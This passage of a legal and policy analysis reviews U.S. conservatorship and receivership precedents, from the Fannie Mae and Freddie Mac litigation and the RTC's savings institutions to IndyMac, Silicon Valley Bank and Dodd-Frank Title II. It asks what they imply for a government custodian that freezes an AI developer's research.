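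Brown drew the rest of her argument from older law. Congress modeled the Recovery Act on a bank statute that took the word "conservator" from a tradition in which a conservator looks after a person or company unable to protect itself. Judges normally assume that a borrowed legal term keeps its established meaning unless Congress says otherwise. Brown therefore read the clause on FHFA's own interests narrowly. In her view, it let the agency make deals that benefited itself, which a trustee normally may not do, but did not free it from every duty to the companies.

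Some of Brown's best evidence came from officials. In 2008 FHFA's director said the aim of conservatorship was to return the companies to normal business. In 2012, as Brown pointed out in her dissent from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Treasury announced the amendment as a step toward "responsibly winding down" Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which is a receiver's job. The following April FHFA's acting director told a Senate committee that the companies would not be building capital as a step toward regaining their former status. FHFA's own 2011 rule was even more awkward for the agency. It said that letting a company pay out its capital during a conservatorship would be inconsistent with the agency's statutory goals, because the payout would remove capital just when the conservator was supposed to be rehabilitating the company.

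The majority had a fair reply to her reading of the statute. The Act gives a conservator many powers outside the two clauses she relied on, including the power to operate the company and sell its assets, and it does not say that a conservator may act "only" to restore soundness. She also conceded that the line between conservator and receiver might not be absolute, and that everything FHFA did before August 2012 was proper. Her dissent therefore rests on a judgment of degree, that a dividend of 10 percent was acceptable but one that took everything was not. Her strongest point is that the amendment left no way out of the conservatorship, and the majority never showed how the companies could have left under its terms.

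### From the Fifth Circuit to the Supreme Court

Another group of shareholders sued in Texas in 2016 and lost in the trial court. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit, sitting en banc (with all its judges rather than the usual three), reinstated their claim that FHFA had exceeded its powers as conservator. The judges were badly divided and did not strike the amendment down, but they let the shareholders pursue an argument that the D.C. Circuit had dismissed two years earlier. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

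In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled for FHFA in an opinion by Justice Alito. The justices disagreed about other parts of the case but were unanimous on the conservator's powers.

Alito began closer to Brown than to the D.C. Circuit majority. He wrote that when FHFA acts as conservator, "its mission is rehabilitation", and its conservatorship is to that extent like any other. He cited the Minnesota case about the savings institution's branch leases as support. He also wrote that a conservator's actions "must be" necessary to make the company sound and solvent, and appropriate to carry on its business and preserve its assets.

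He then turned to the clause that lets FHFA act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". He reasoned that those last three words let FHFA choose a form of rehabilitation that is not best for the company, so long as it benefits the agency and, through it, the public. Here the public was everyone who relied on a stable mortgage market. FHFA had watched the companies borrow for years to pay dividends, and the Treasury's cap was about to return. It could reasonably conclude that the public would be safer if dividends could never again reduce the money set aside for losses.

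The shareholders had three answers, and the Court rejected them all:

- They said the companies were about to become profitable, so that taking their earnings made further draws more likely. The Court replied that this depended on speculative forecasts, and that FHFA could choose the safer course after several bad years.
- They said the companies could have paid in kind by letting the liquidation preference grow. The Court read the stock certificates as requiring cash. Under those terms, a missed payment increased the preference and raised the dividend rate to 12 percent until the company caught up in cash, so the debt would only have been postponed.
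- They said that a company unable to build capital or leave conservatorship was on its way to liquidation. The Court replied that the companies were still doing business on a very large scale.

The Court held only that FHFA had stayed within its authority in agreeing to the amendment. It declined to say whether the agency had made "a particularly good" business decision.

In the same case the Court ruled that Congress could not bar the President from firing FHFA's single director without cause. An official with this much freedom to decide what serves the public therefore answers to the White House. The same would presumably be true of an AI custodian led by a single director.

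### Where the two rulings differ

FHFA won in both courts, but for different reasons. The D.C. Circuit held that a conservator has no enforceable duty to restore a firm. The Supreme Court wrote that restoring the firm is the conservator's mission, but that the agency has wide freedom to decide how to do that and for whose benefit.

The difference would matter if a conservator did not try to restore the firm. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, shareholders could not complain on that ground alone, because the Act permits restoration but does not require it. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, they would have an argument, and the agency would need to describe its plan as some kind of rehabilitation and explain why it was appropriate for carrying on the business.

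However, the Supreme Court set a low bar for meeting that description. It accepted that the amendment ensured the companies could never build up their own capital, repay the Treasury or leave conservatorship, yet still called the result a "path of rehabilitation". The Court seems to have used "rehabilitation" in an unusual sense, to mean keeping the companies able to do their job in the mortgage market, whether or not their owners ever got them back. For shareholders, this differs little in practice from the conservator having no duty to rehabilitate at all.

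The Supreme Court's remarks about the conservator's mission also may not firmly bind later courts. FHFA would have won even if "may" gave the conservator permission rather than a duty, so a future judge could treat those remarks as unnecessary to the decision. Alito cited the D.C. Circuit's opinion for other purposes but did not discuss its reading of the word. Still, a lower court would be reluctant to ignore a unanimous passage about the office it was considering.

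The Court called the "or the Agency" clause a distinctive feature of an FHFA conservatorship, but the bank statute has nearly the same clause, as Brown pointed out in 2017. The Court's reasoning would probably also apply to the FDIC as conservator of a bank, and to any new custodian whose powers Congress copied from either law.

### The companies never stopped working

Both courts relied on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's continued business to reject the claim of a disguised liquidation. In the four years after the amendment, the two companies bought at least 11 million mortgages on single-family homes, and Fannie Mae issued more than $1.5 trillion in mortgage-backed securities. The D.C. Circuit found this enough to show that nobody was liquidating them. The Supreme Court repeated the figures and added that nothing in the amendment kept the companies from operating "at full steam".

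Even Brown accepted that the companies were operating at a profit, though she objected to where the profit went. Every judge in these cases was considering a conservator that took money out of a business but kept it running, so no court had to decide whether a conservator may stop a business from operating.

A freeze would reverse these facts, because a custodian of an AI developer would leave the assets where they were and halt much of the work. It would have nothing like the 11 million mortgages to show that it was carrying on the business. But it would not be deliberately draining the company in the way that troubled Brown. Each side could find some support in the rulings, which do not settle the matter.

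The Supreme Court's idea of the public interest has a similar limit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac serve the public by supporting the mortgage market, so FHFA could serve the public while keeping the companies operating. The justices never had to consider a conservator who thought the public would be safer if the company did less.

### The shareholders' contract verdict

Shareholders eventually won something on a different legal theory. A share of stock is partly a contract between the company and the shareholder. Under the state laws that apply to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, contracts carry an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. This covenant bars a party with discretion under the contract from using it arbitrarily or unreasonably, in a way that deprives the other side of what it reasonably expected.

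The D.C. Circuit had left room for such a claim in 2017. It held that FHFA takes over the shareholders' right to sue on the company's behalf, even when FHFA would have to sue itself. This barred the claim that the agency had breached its duties to Fannie Mae. But the court held that shareholders keep their own contract claims during a conservatorship. It inferred this partly from the conservator's power to repudiate burdensome contracts, which would be pointless if a takeover canceled the company's obligations. The stock certificates left dividends to the board's "sole discretion", so the shareholders had no right to any particular dividend, but they could still argue that FHFA had acted unreasonably in ruling out dividends altogether.

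By the time the case reached a jury in 2022, this was the only claim left. The trial judge let the shareholders seek damages only for the fall in the value of their shares, not for the dividends they said they had lost. They measured that fall by the roughly $1.6 billion drop on the day FHFA announced the amendment. The first jury could not agree. On August 14, 2023, a second jury found for the shareholders and awarded $612.4 million, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounted in an opinion refusing FHFA's request to set the verdict aside. With interest, the judgment came to $812 million.

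The D.C. Circuit upheld the jury's verdict on July 24, 2026. Judge Ginsburg, who had helped write the 2017 ruling in FHFA's favor, wrote the opinion. FHFA's main argument was that the Supreme Court had already found the amendment reasonable. Ginsburg answered that the justices had considered whether FHFA could reasonably think the amendment served the public, while the jury had to decide whether it violated shareholders' reasonable expectations. The jury had heard evidence that it did. Witnesses called the sweep unprecedented. Two weeks before the announcement, officials had received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the 10 percent dividend, and had responded with what the court called a "renewed push" for the change.

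FHFA also argued that the contracts left no gap for an implied promise to fill, because the Recovery Act, which forms part of them, lets the agency act in its own interests. The court disagreed because, under Delaware and Virginia law, the more discretion a contract gives one party, the stronger the reason to require good faith in using it. The legal blog Notice & Comment observed that the case was less about administrative law than about what an agency owes as a party to a contract.

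A conservator can therefore act within its statutory powers and still have to pay damages. So far the amount has been small, with the judgment equal to about half of one percent of the extra $151.2 billion that the Treasury collected through 2022. The D.C. Circuit refused to let one group of shareholders seek $48 billion based on what they had paid for their shares or spent in reliance on the contract. An award of damages also does not require FHFA to undo anything.

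The implied covenant protects what people expected when they made the contract. Ginsburg also wrote that if FHFA sold new shares and then imposed another sweep, the buyers could not call it unprecedented, because they would have known what the agency was willing to do. By the same logic, people who bought shares in an AI developer after Congress had openly authorized a custodian to halt its research would find it hard to claim surprise. Those who had invested earlier would have a better case.

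## Have conservators ever held a firm still, and for how long?

Conservators have often stopped part of a firm's business. The RTC did so at hundreds of failed savings institutions, which it ran for about thirteen months on average. The conservatorship of Franklin Savings in Kansas lasted almost two and a half years, and the owners then spent more than a decade arguing that the conservator had actually been liquidating the firm. FHFA has been conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for more than eighteen years. None of these firms stopped operating entirely, but they are the nearest precedents for a freeze.

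### The RTC's 706 conservatorships

When the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) began work on August 9, 1989, the government already had 262 failed savings institutions in conservatorship. The agency lacked the money to pay all their depositors and the staff to sell so many firms at once, so it used conservatorship to keep them open in the meantime. According to *Managing the Crisis* (1998), the FDIC's history of the period's bank and savings failures, 706 institutions went through the program. The number in conservatorship peaked at 353 in 1990, and the last case ended in 1995.

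Each conservatorship began with a receivership. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions, closed the insolvent firm and appointed the RTC as its receiver. The deposits and nearly all the assets passed immediately to a newly chartered institution, and the RTC became its conservator. Because the new institution was a mutual association, it had no shareholders waiting to get it back.

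An RTC employee, known as the managing agent, then took charge. Most of the staff kept their jobs, and depositors could still use their accounts. The managing agent had to hold down operating losses, limit growth, end speculative business, and stop waste, fraud and abuse by insiders. The RTC also wanted each institution to shrink by making fewer new loans and selling assets.

This resembles a mild version of an AI freeze, in which a laboratory would keep serving its existing models but stop training new ones. But the RTC never stopped lending altogether. While in the program, the institutions added $77.5 billion in assets through new loans, purchases and other adjustments.

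The RTC also did not try to keep the firms intact. It dealt with 747 failed institutions, including 41 that never entered conservatorship. Their combined assets fell by almost two-fifths, from $402.6 billion at takeover to $244.9 billion by the time the RTC sold or closed them. Depositors withdrew about 30 percent of their money, partly because the RTC stopped offering the high interest rates that had attracted many of them. The RTC sold the most marketable assets first. It came to offer sound home loans for sale as soon as a conservatorship began, because the portfolios lost value as borrowers repaid early. Institutions that waited a long time for a buyer were therefore left with fewer assets worth buying.

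Conservatorship itself did some of this damage. News of a government takeover drove away regular depositors and good loans, so in July 1990 the RTC and the Office of Thrift Supervision began selling some troubled institutions before a conservator took over. The 39 institutions sold this way cost the RTC 12.9 percent of their assets, compared with 19.7 percent for ordinary sales, but most of that difference disappears without the disastrous failures of 1989. Key staff might also leave, which the RTC treated as a reason to sell an institution sooner. Such departures would probably hurt an AI laboratory more than a savings institution, whose value lay mostly in its deposits and loans.

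The time an institution spent in conservatorship varied with the date of the takeover:

| Conservatorship began | Institutions | Average days until sale or closure |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 9, 1989 | 262 | 454 |
| Rest of 1989 | 56 | 356 |
| 1990 | 207 | 323 |
| 1991 | 123 | 429 |
| 1992 | 50 | 596 |
| 1993 | 8 | 350 |
| All | 706 | 412 |

Much of this variation came from gaps in congressional funding. The FDIC could draw on insurance premiums from banks, but the RTC needed a new law whenever its money for covering losses ran out. The longest gap lasted 21 months, from the end of March 1992 to December 17, 1993, which probably explains why the institutions that entered conservatorship in 1992 waited longest.

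The delay was expensive. Operating losses at the conservatorships had fallen every year, from $5.4 billion in 1989 to $669 million in 1992, but almost doubled to $1.3 billion in 1993, when few sales were possible. Part of the cost was interest, because the institutions were financing bad assets with insured deposits, which cost more than the RTC's own borrowing. According to the FDIC, a stronger economy limited the cost of the delay. Of the roughly $87.5 billion that the entire cleanup cost taxpayers, about 82 percent came from institutions that failed in 1989 and 1990, many of them insolvent long before the RTC arrived, so the later delay was probably a small part of the total.

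Political pressure also affected the pace. Members of Congress at first warned the RTC not to dump assets on weak property markets. By the spring of 1990 they were complaining that the RTC was too slow, and it sold or closed 155 institutions in about three months.

All 706 conservatorships ended in much the same way, with the RTC selling the institution or paying off its depositors and a second receivership handling whatever was left.

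### Franklin Savings and the switch to a receiver

Franklin Savings did have owners who wanted it back, including a holding company that owned about 94 percent of its stock. Franklin's deposits grew from $200 million to $11 billion during the 1980s, according to *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States* (Clement, Schiffer and colleagues), the government's 2005 brief in one of the many lawsuits that followed. Most of the growth was unstable money placed through brokers. Junk bonds and derivatives made up about 35 percent of Franklin's assets. On February 15, 1990, the Office of Thrift Supervision found Franklin in an unsafe and unsound condition and appointed the RTC as conservator. The owners said Franklin met every capital requirement at the time.

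A federal judge in Kansas agreed with the owners that the appointment was arbitrary, but the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling in 1991. In July 1992, after about 29 months of conservatorship, the regulator changed the RTC's role from conservator to receiver. The RTC then liquidated Franklin (Tenth Circuit, 2004).

The owners went to court again to challenge the switch from conservator to receiver. In *Franklin Savings Association v. Office of Thrift Supervision*, Judge Brorby (1994) held for the Tenth Circuit that no court could review it. Under the statute, a savings institution had 30 days to challenge the appointment of a conservator or receiver. A separate clause let the regulator replace a conservator with a receiver "without any prior notice, hearing, or other action", and preserved only the right to challenge the "original appointment". The statute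 also barred courts from interfering with a conservator or receiver except where it expressly allowed them to. Franklin had already challenged the original appointment and lost, so it had no further right to review.

Franklin argued that the Constitution nevertheless required a new hearing, because a conservator takes property temporarily and a receiver takes it permanently. Brorby answered that the owners had already lost control of all the assets when the conservator took over. The receiver took nothing more from them, and they might still get whatever remained after the creditors were paid. The regulator also needed the same grounds for either appointment and could have chosen a receiver at the start.

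The weak point in this reasoning is the claim that the owners lost nothing more. Owners under a conservator have no control, but they can still hope to get a working firm back, and liquidation ends that hope. In 1991 the same court noted that appointing a conservator "is not a judgment to divest the owner of his property", and described liquidation as more severe. In 1994 it set that remark aside as unnecessary to the earlier decision, so the owners got a hearing on the conservatorship but not on the liquidation.

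Brorby wrote that the court was "concerned the lack of judicial review could be used to conceal federal mismanagement". He took comfort from the possibility that owners could sue for compensation afterward if the RTC mismanaged or improperly carried out a liquidation, though he did not decide whether such a suit would succeed.

Franklin's owners had already sued over the RTC's conduct as conservator, and their case reached the Tenth Circuit in 1999. Under the order that appointed the RTC, the appointment was "not for the purpose of liquidation", but the owners claimed that the RTC had secretly liquidated Franklin anyway. They pointed to three sets of hurried asset sales in saturated markets, and to the RTC's failure to cancel some expensive bonds before it published reports that set off large losses on them. They alleged that the RTC was draining Franklin's capital to justify the original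 takeover, and that this cost Franklin about $500 million in potential profits.

When Franklin's owners tried the remedy that had reassured Brorby, Judge Murphy (1999) rejected their suit without deciding whether their allegations were true. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for wrongful acts, exempts decisions that call for an official's judgment on matters of policy. A conservator has the power to sell assets, so only the RTC's intent could have turned the sales into a covert liquidation, and Murphy held that courts could not examine intent in such a suit. He acknowledged that this rule would protect an official who deliberately subverted a duty, as long as the official's outward acts didn't reveal it. The suit ended before the owners could demand documents or testimony.

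The exemption does not cover an official who disobeys a specific, mandatory instruction. The owners cited twenty passages from RTC manuals, but Murphy found that most of those they relied on, such as a policy of maintaining the value of assets, only stated general goals. An order to "preserve" an AI laboratory would also state only a general goal. A flat ban on selling or copying particular assets would be easier to enforce.

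The owners also failed to win compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their claim, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2004. Clement and colleagues defended the result by arguing that anyone who buys an insured savings institution accepts that regulators may seize it if it becomes unsafe. They contrasted Franklin with a railroad and a laundry that the government had seized in wartime, whose owners had accepted no such condition. AI developers have not accepted one either, so their owners would presumably have a stronger claim to compensation than Franklin's did.

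### Eighteen years at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

FHFA placed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship on September 6, 2008, and both were still there in early December 2026, more than 18 years later. That is about sixteen times as long as the average RTC conservatorship. The Recovery Act sets no maximum length for a conservatorship, and the Treasury's money kept the companies from triggering the 60-day rule that would have forced them into receivership.

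FHFA immediately halted the companies' lobbying and their dividends to existing shareholders. The larger change was to the mortgages and securities that the companies held as investments, as distinct from the much larger pools they guaranteed for other investors. The Treasury agreements limited each company's own portfolio to $900 billion at the end of 2009, and the limit then fell by 10 percent a year toward a final level of $250 billion. The 2012 amendment that redirected the companies' profits to the Treasury also raised the annual cut to 15 percent, which moved the date for reaching the final limit from 2022 to 2018. A 2021 change lowered the final limit to $225 billion.

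This is the clearest case of a conservatorship shrinking one line of business for years while the main business continued. The instruction was easy to check because it consisted of amounts and dates. It was also fairly easy to follow, since a mortgage portfolio shrinks on its own as homeowners repay their loans, as long as the company buys few replacements.

But a conservator that holds back part of a business for a decade keeps the power to expand it again. In January 2026 President Trump said he was ordering the purchase of $200 billion in mortgage bonds, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were to buy. Sinnock (2026) reported in *Fannie, Freddie reform outlook shifts as Pulte takes on new role* that by June the future of this buying was one of the main questions at an industry conference.

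Critics of the long conservatorship argue that nobody meant it to last. In 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called it a "time out" in which the country should settle the companies' future. FHFA said it would end the conservatorships once it had restored the companies to a safe and solvent condition, but gave no date. The RTC's record also suggests that a conservatorship normally lasts a year or two, and the 60-day rule shows that Congress did not want an insolvent company to linger. But Congress set no deadline for solvent companies, and the D.C. Circuit's 2017 ruling did not require FHFA to hurry.

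FHFA waited mainly because it believed that Congress, which had created the companies, should decide what would replace them. In February 2012 the agency sent Congress a strategic plan subtitled "The Next Chapter in a Story that Needs an Ending". A Senate committee approved a bill to replace both companies in 2014, but the full Senate never voted on it. The companies also needed much more capital before they could safely stand alone, since they back trillions of dollars of mortgages. That reason is less convincing, because for years the conservator's own agreement with the Treasury prevented them from building capital. A more lasting worry is that investors might demand higher returns if they doubted the Treasury's support, which would make mortgages more expensive.

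The latest plan for release was a sale of shares to the public, which the Trump administration began considering in 2025. In June 2026 the companies' share prices dipped on news that FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, would also become acting director of national intelligence. Analysts expected his second job to delay the release further (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). Days later, Trump said a share sale was still possible (Wolak, 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). On October 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November, Pascus (2026) was describing the effort as a failure with several causes, involving both Trump and Pulte, in *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie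 Mac Privatization Fell Apart*.

The investor Bill Ackman, a longtime shareholder in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, wants their conservatorships to end by the close of 2027. He warned that Democrats could otherwise "weaponize" the companies (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). Ackman stands to profit from a release, but his warning applies to any open-ended conservatorship. Each new administration inherits control of the firm, and its plans for a mortgage company or an AI laboratory may be very different from those of the administration that took it over.

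### Who paid, and why some conservatorships ended

| | What the conservator stopped or cut back | Who bore the cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTC conservatorships | Growth, speculative business and much new lending | Mainly taxpayers | Sale or payment of depositors, then receivership |
| Franklin Savings | The owners' control; it also sold large blocks of assets | The owners, by their own account | Receivership and liquidation |
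| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Lobbying, dividends to existing shareholders and growth of their own portfolios | Taxpayers at first, later shareholders | Still in conservatorship in December 2026 |

The RTC's conservatorships lost money every month, so the government had a strong reason to end them, and it sold the institutions whenever Congress provided the funds. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been profitable most of the time since 2012, largely to the Treasury's benefit, so officials have been under little financial pressure to release them.

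A fully frozen AI developer would lose money, as the RTC's institutions did, and whoever was covering the losses would soon want to sell it, whether or not the research had become safer. If the custodian could keep selling access to existing models, the developer might cover its own costs, and the conservatorship could then last as long as Fannie Mae's. In either case, the length of the freeze could depend on the developer's finances unless the law tied its end to the danger that had justified it.

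## Does a receiver have to close the business?

A receiver has to wind up the failed company, but it can keep the company's business going and sell it to someone else. The company is a legal person with shareholders, debts and a charter. Its business consists of branches, staff, customers and contracts, which a bank's receiver can transfer to a new owner over a weekend and then spend years winding up the company. The Eighth Circuit wrote that a receiver does not need to keep the business open, but many failed banks open on Monday morning under another name.

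### Selling the business whole

Receivers used to sell a failed bank's assets first and pay its depositors afterward. According to an FDIC handbook, this took about six years on average for federally supervised banks between 1865 and 1933, and at least one case took 21 years. In the 1920s liquidations, depositors got back only about 60 percent of their money, so they had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

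The FDIC now usually arranges a "purchase and assumption", in which a healthy bank purchases some or all of the failed bank's assets and assumes its deposits. It works roughly as follows:

1. The authority that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC takes possession of the premises, records and loans, and changes the locks.
2. FDIC staff and the bank's own employees bring the accounts up to the closing date. They prepare two inventories, one for the buyer and one for the receivership.
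3. The receiver transfers the deposits and the chosen assets to the buyer. It does not need the consent of a court or of the people whose contracts it is transferring.
4. The buyer reopens the branches, and customers keep using their accounts.
5. The receiver sells whatever the buyer did not take and pays the remaining claims in order of priority.

Creditors left behind in the receivership have few grounds to object, because federal law caps the receiver's liability to each of them at what that creditor would have received if the FDIC had simply liquidated the assets.

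The FDIC cannot save a bank's business for its own sake. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Insolvency of Systemically Significant Financial Companies (SSFCs)* (2010), it must choose the method that costs the deposit insurance fund least, unless the Treasury Secretary and the bank regulators agree that that method would seriously damage the economy or financial stability. Selling the business whole often meets this test because the business has value as a going concern.

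### Bridge institutions and their deadlines

If no buyer is ready for a weekend sale, the receiver can move the business to a bridge institution, a new bank chartered by the Comptroller of the Currency. The FDIC appoints its five to ten directors and can provide operating money in place of capital. The receiver then transfers deposits and assets to the new bank as it would to a buyer.

The bank statute in the U.S. Code lets the FDIC set up a bridge institution if doing so costs no more than liquidation, if the community needs the bank's services, or if keeping the bank open is best for depositors or the public. Congress added that the FDIC should keep honoring the failed bank's commitments to creditworthy customers, "especially creditworthy farmers, small businesses, and households". A bridge institution is therefore supposed to operate like an open bank, although the FDIC may also give it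 "any other temporary function".

Under the Recovery Act, a temporary successor called a "limited-life regulated entity" would inherit Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's charter. It would take over only the assets and debts that FHFA chose to transfer, and the debts could not exceed the assets.

| | Bridge institution for a bank | Limited-life successor to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory in a receivership? | No | Yes |
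| Basic term | 2 years | 2 years |
| Extensions | Up to three, of 1 year each | Up to three, of 1 year each |
| What ends its temporary status early | A merger, a sale of at least 80 percent of its stock or, if the FDIC chooses, a sale of a majority of the stock or of nearly all the assets | A sale of at least 80 percent of its stock |
| If nobody buys it | The FDIC must dissolve it, acting as its receiver | FHFA must wind up its affairs |

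Both kinds of successor can therefore last at most five years before being sold or wound up. This deadline fits awkwardly with other parts of the Recovery Act, because the same section of the U.S. Code protects the charter from revocation and allows FHFA not to sell the successor's stock. The section does not seem to explain what would happen to the charter if five years passed without a buyer. This question has never arisen, because neither company has entered receivership.

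### One agency with two titles

A business can also stay open when one agency holds both roles, as the RTC did when it was receiver of a failed institution and conservator of its successor.

On March 15, 1991, for example, the Office of Thrift Supervision took control of Bell Savings, in Pennsylvania, and appointed the RTC as conservator. Four days later the regulator decided that the bank could not continue as a going concern and changed the RTC's role to receiver. It also made the RTC conservator of a newly chartered Bell Federal, which took over deposits and other obligations from the old bank. A four-day conservatorship like the first may be weak evidence of a bank's prospects. The Congressional Research Service notes that regulators may appoint a conservator simply because they have to act before they can investigate.

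The arrangement could make it unclear in which role the RTC held an asset. Two former Bell executives sued for nearly $500,000 in pension and profit-sharing money, which the RTC was withholding because it suspected them of fraud. In *Gross v. Bell Savings Bank*, Judge Roth (1992) noted that it was unclear whether the RTC held the money as receiver of the old bank or as conservator of the new one. The Third Circuit did not need to decide, because it ruled that courts could not order the RTC, in either role, to release the money. A law that split an AI developer in the same way would need to state which of the two companies held the model weights.

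Roth also wrote that normal business ends when a bank goes into receivership. That was true of Bell Savings as a company, but much of its business continued at Bell Federal for about another year, until Bell Federal entered receivership too.

### IndyMac, 2008 to 2009

IndyMac was a much larger savings institution in Pasadena, California, with $32 billion in assets. It had relied on unstable funding and made risky mortgage loans in places where house prices were rising fast. The Office of Thrift Supervision closed it on Friday, July 11, 2008. That day's press release from the FDIC (2008) described the agency only as conservator, but the Office of Thrift Supervision's official notice, *IndyMac Bank, F.S.B., Pasadena, CA; Notice of Appointment of Receiver* (2008), named the FDIC both receiver of the old IndyMac Bank and conservator of a new IndyMac Federal Bank.

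The new bank received the insured deposits and nearly all the assets. Customers lost online and telephone banking for the weekend, but all 33 branches opened at their normal hours on Monday. About 10,000 depositors had roughly $1 billion above the insurance limit. They became creditors of the old bank for that amount, and the FDIC paid them half of it in advance.

The FDIC probably could not use a bridge institution, because the law then allowed them only for banks, not for savings institutions. Congress extended them to savings institutions in the Recovery Act, which became law nineteen days after IndyMac failed.

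As conservator, the FDIC said it would run IndyMac Federal "to maximize the value of the institution for a future sale" and to keep banking services available locally. It had no plan to restore the bank to its former owners. It installed its own chief operating officer, John Bovenzi, as chief executive, moved the bank toward steadier deposits, and began easing mortgage terms for struggling borrowers. The FDIC estimated that the modified loans were worth $423 million more than foreclosure would have brought in.

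On December 31, 2008, the FDIC signed a letter of intent with a group of private investors, whose bid would cost the insurance fund the least. The sale closed on March 19, 2009, a little over eight months after the takeover, and the branches reopened the next day as OneWest Bank. According to the FDIC, OneWest took all the deposits and bought about $20.7 billion of assets at a discount of $4.7 billion. By then the bank's deposits had fallen to $6.4 billion, from $19 billion before it failed, partly because the FDIC had kept the deposits placed through brokers.

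The expected cost to the insurance fund rose throughout:

| Date of estimate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| July 11, 2008 (closure) | $4 billion to $8 billion |
| Around the letter of intent, December 31, 2008 | $8.5 billion to $9.4 billion |
| March 2009 (completed sale) | $10.7 billion |

IndyMac Federal lost $2.6 billion in the last quarter of 2008 alone, as the property market worsened. A custodian that keeps a business while looking for a buyer bears the risk that the business will lose value. Selling sooner might not have left the FDIC better off, though, since a buyer in July could have demanded a large discount in case prices fell.

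The uninsured depositors received nothing more from the sale, even though the business had survived. Congress helped many of them in 2010 by applying the increase in the insurance limit, from $100,000 to $250,000, to banks that had failed since the start of 2008.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023. The bank lent mainly to technology start-ups and had $167 billion in assets. The FDIC, as receiver, moved all the deposits and substantially all the assets to a new Silicon Valley Bridge Bank. It did this to gain time to stabilize the bank and market the business, according to the FDIC's *Silicon Valley Bridge Bank, N.A* (2024).

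Faegre Drinker (2023), a law firm, wrote that the FDIC at first received no realistic offers. On March 26, sixteen days after the closure, the FDIC agreed to sell all the bridge bank's deposits and loans to First-Citizens Bank & Trust Company of North Carolina. The 17 branches opened under their new owner the next morning. Depositors kept their cards, checks and account numbers, and none lost money in the sale.

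First Citizens bought $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion and kept the name Silicon Valley Bank for the business, according to Built In's *First Citizens Bank to Acquire Silicon Valley Bank*. The FDIC agreed to share losses on commercial loans and in return received rights to First Citizens stock worth up to $500 million. About $90 billion of the old bank's assets, more than half the total, stayed with the receiver. Cleary Gottlieb's *First Citizens Assumes All Deposits and Loans of Silicon Valley Bridge Bank* lists other things First Citizens did not have to take, including deposits in cryptocurrency and the branches in Germany, Canada and Hong Kong, though it received an option to buy those branches.

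After the sale, the bridge bank was also a shell. The FDIC told the bridge bank's creditors to send their claims to the FDIC as receiver.

The sale was much quicker than IndyMac's, but the bridge bank was not a complete success. Byrne reports in *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework* that Travis Hill, as acting chair of the FDIC, later described the limits of bridge banks in a speech on the failures of 2023. A bridge bank has to win back customers who have just watched their bank fail, and a buyer knows that the FDIC is in a hurry.

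### Dodd-Frank: receivership without conservatorship

The bank statute did not cover the large financial groups that failed or nearly failed in 2008, most of which fell under ordinary bankruptcy law. The Obama administration proposed a new system for them in March 2009, and in December the House passed the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. Both the proposal and the House bill were modeled on the FDIC's powers as conservator and receiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the final law kept only the receiver.

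Title II of the Act is a back-up to bankruptcy. The law firm Freshfields explains that officials can use it only if they determine that a company's failure and its treatment under the usual law would seriously harm US financial stability. The company must then be liquidated. In the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on taxpayer funding*, Congress wrote that "No taxpayer funds shall be used to prevent the liquidation" of any company in a Title II receivership. The costs must come from the company's assets or from charges on the financial industry, and taxpayers must not bear any losses.

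This wording suggests why Congress left out conservatorship. A conservator tries to save the company, which can require public money for years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already drawn heavily on the Treasury while in conservatorship, and their shareholders still held their shares. By requiring liquidation, Congress assured voters that the next large company to fail would not get a similar rescue.

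But the Act does not require the receiver to close the company's business. The FDIC's plan for a very large bank is to put only the holding company at the top of the group into receivership. The holding company's shareholders would be wiped out and its lenders would bear losses, while the banks and other subsidiaries stayed open under a bridge company. Congress excluded conservators, whose purpose is to rescue a company, but the FDIC can still keep most of the company's operations running as receiver.

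No company appears to have gone through a Title II receivership, so it is uncertain whether this would work. When the FDIC published a detailed account of its plan in April 2024, its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, admitted that "we have yet to execute an orderly resolution" of one of the largest US banks. He said that until the agency did so, people would question whether it could (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

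A critic in American Banker doubts that there would be money to pay the subsidiaries' bills. Canceling the holding company's debts would improve its accounts but would not bring in any cash. The fund that Congress created for these cases has a zero balance, so the FDIC would have to borrow from the Treasury, which it has strong political reasons to avoid. The same objection would apply to an AI developer, because wiping out its investors would not pay its computing bills.

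### The buyer decides what survives

A custodian's duty to get the best value from a sale matters most for a receiver, who normally has to sell. The duty often favors keeping the business running, but it also means the business goes to whoever offers the best terms. The new owner then decides what to keep. First Citizens could leave the foreign branches behind, and OneWest's investors brought in their own managers.

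The bank statute restricts the choice of buyer in a few cases. The FDIC must have rules against selling to certain people, including former directors and officers who played a material part in transactions that caused the bank substantial losses. Congress also told the FDIC to favor buyers who would use certain buildings to house homeless people, but only when competing offers would bring in the same amount. Congress has otherwise given little weight to what a buyer plans to do with the assets.

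A seller can also attach conditions. The FDIC agreed to share losses on IndyMac's loans only if the buyer continued the program of easing mortgage terms. That condition was easy to reconcile with the duty to maximize value, because the FDIC believed the program made the loans worth more.

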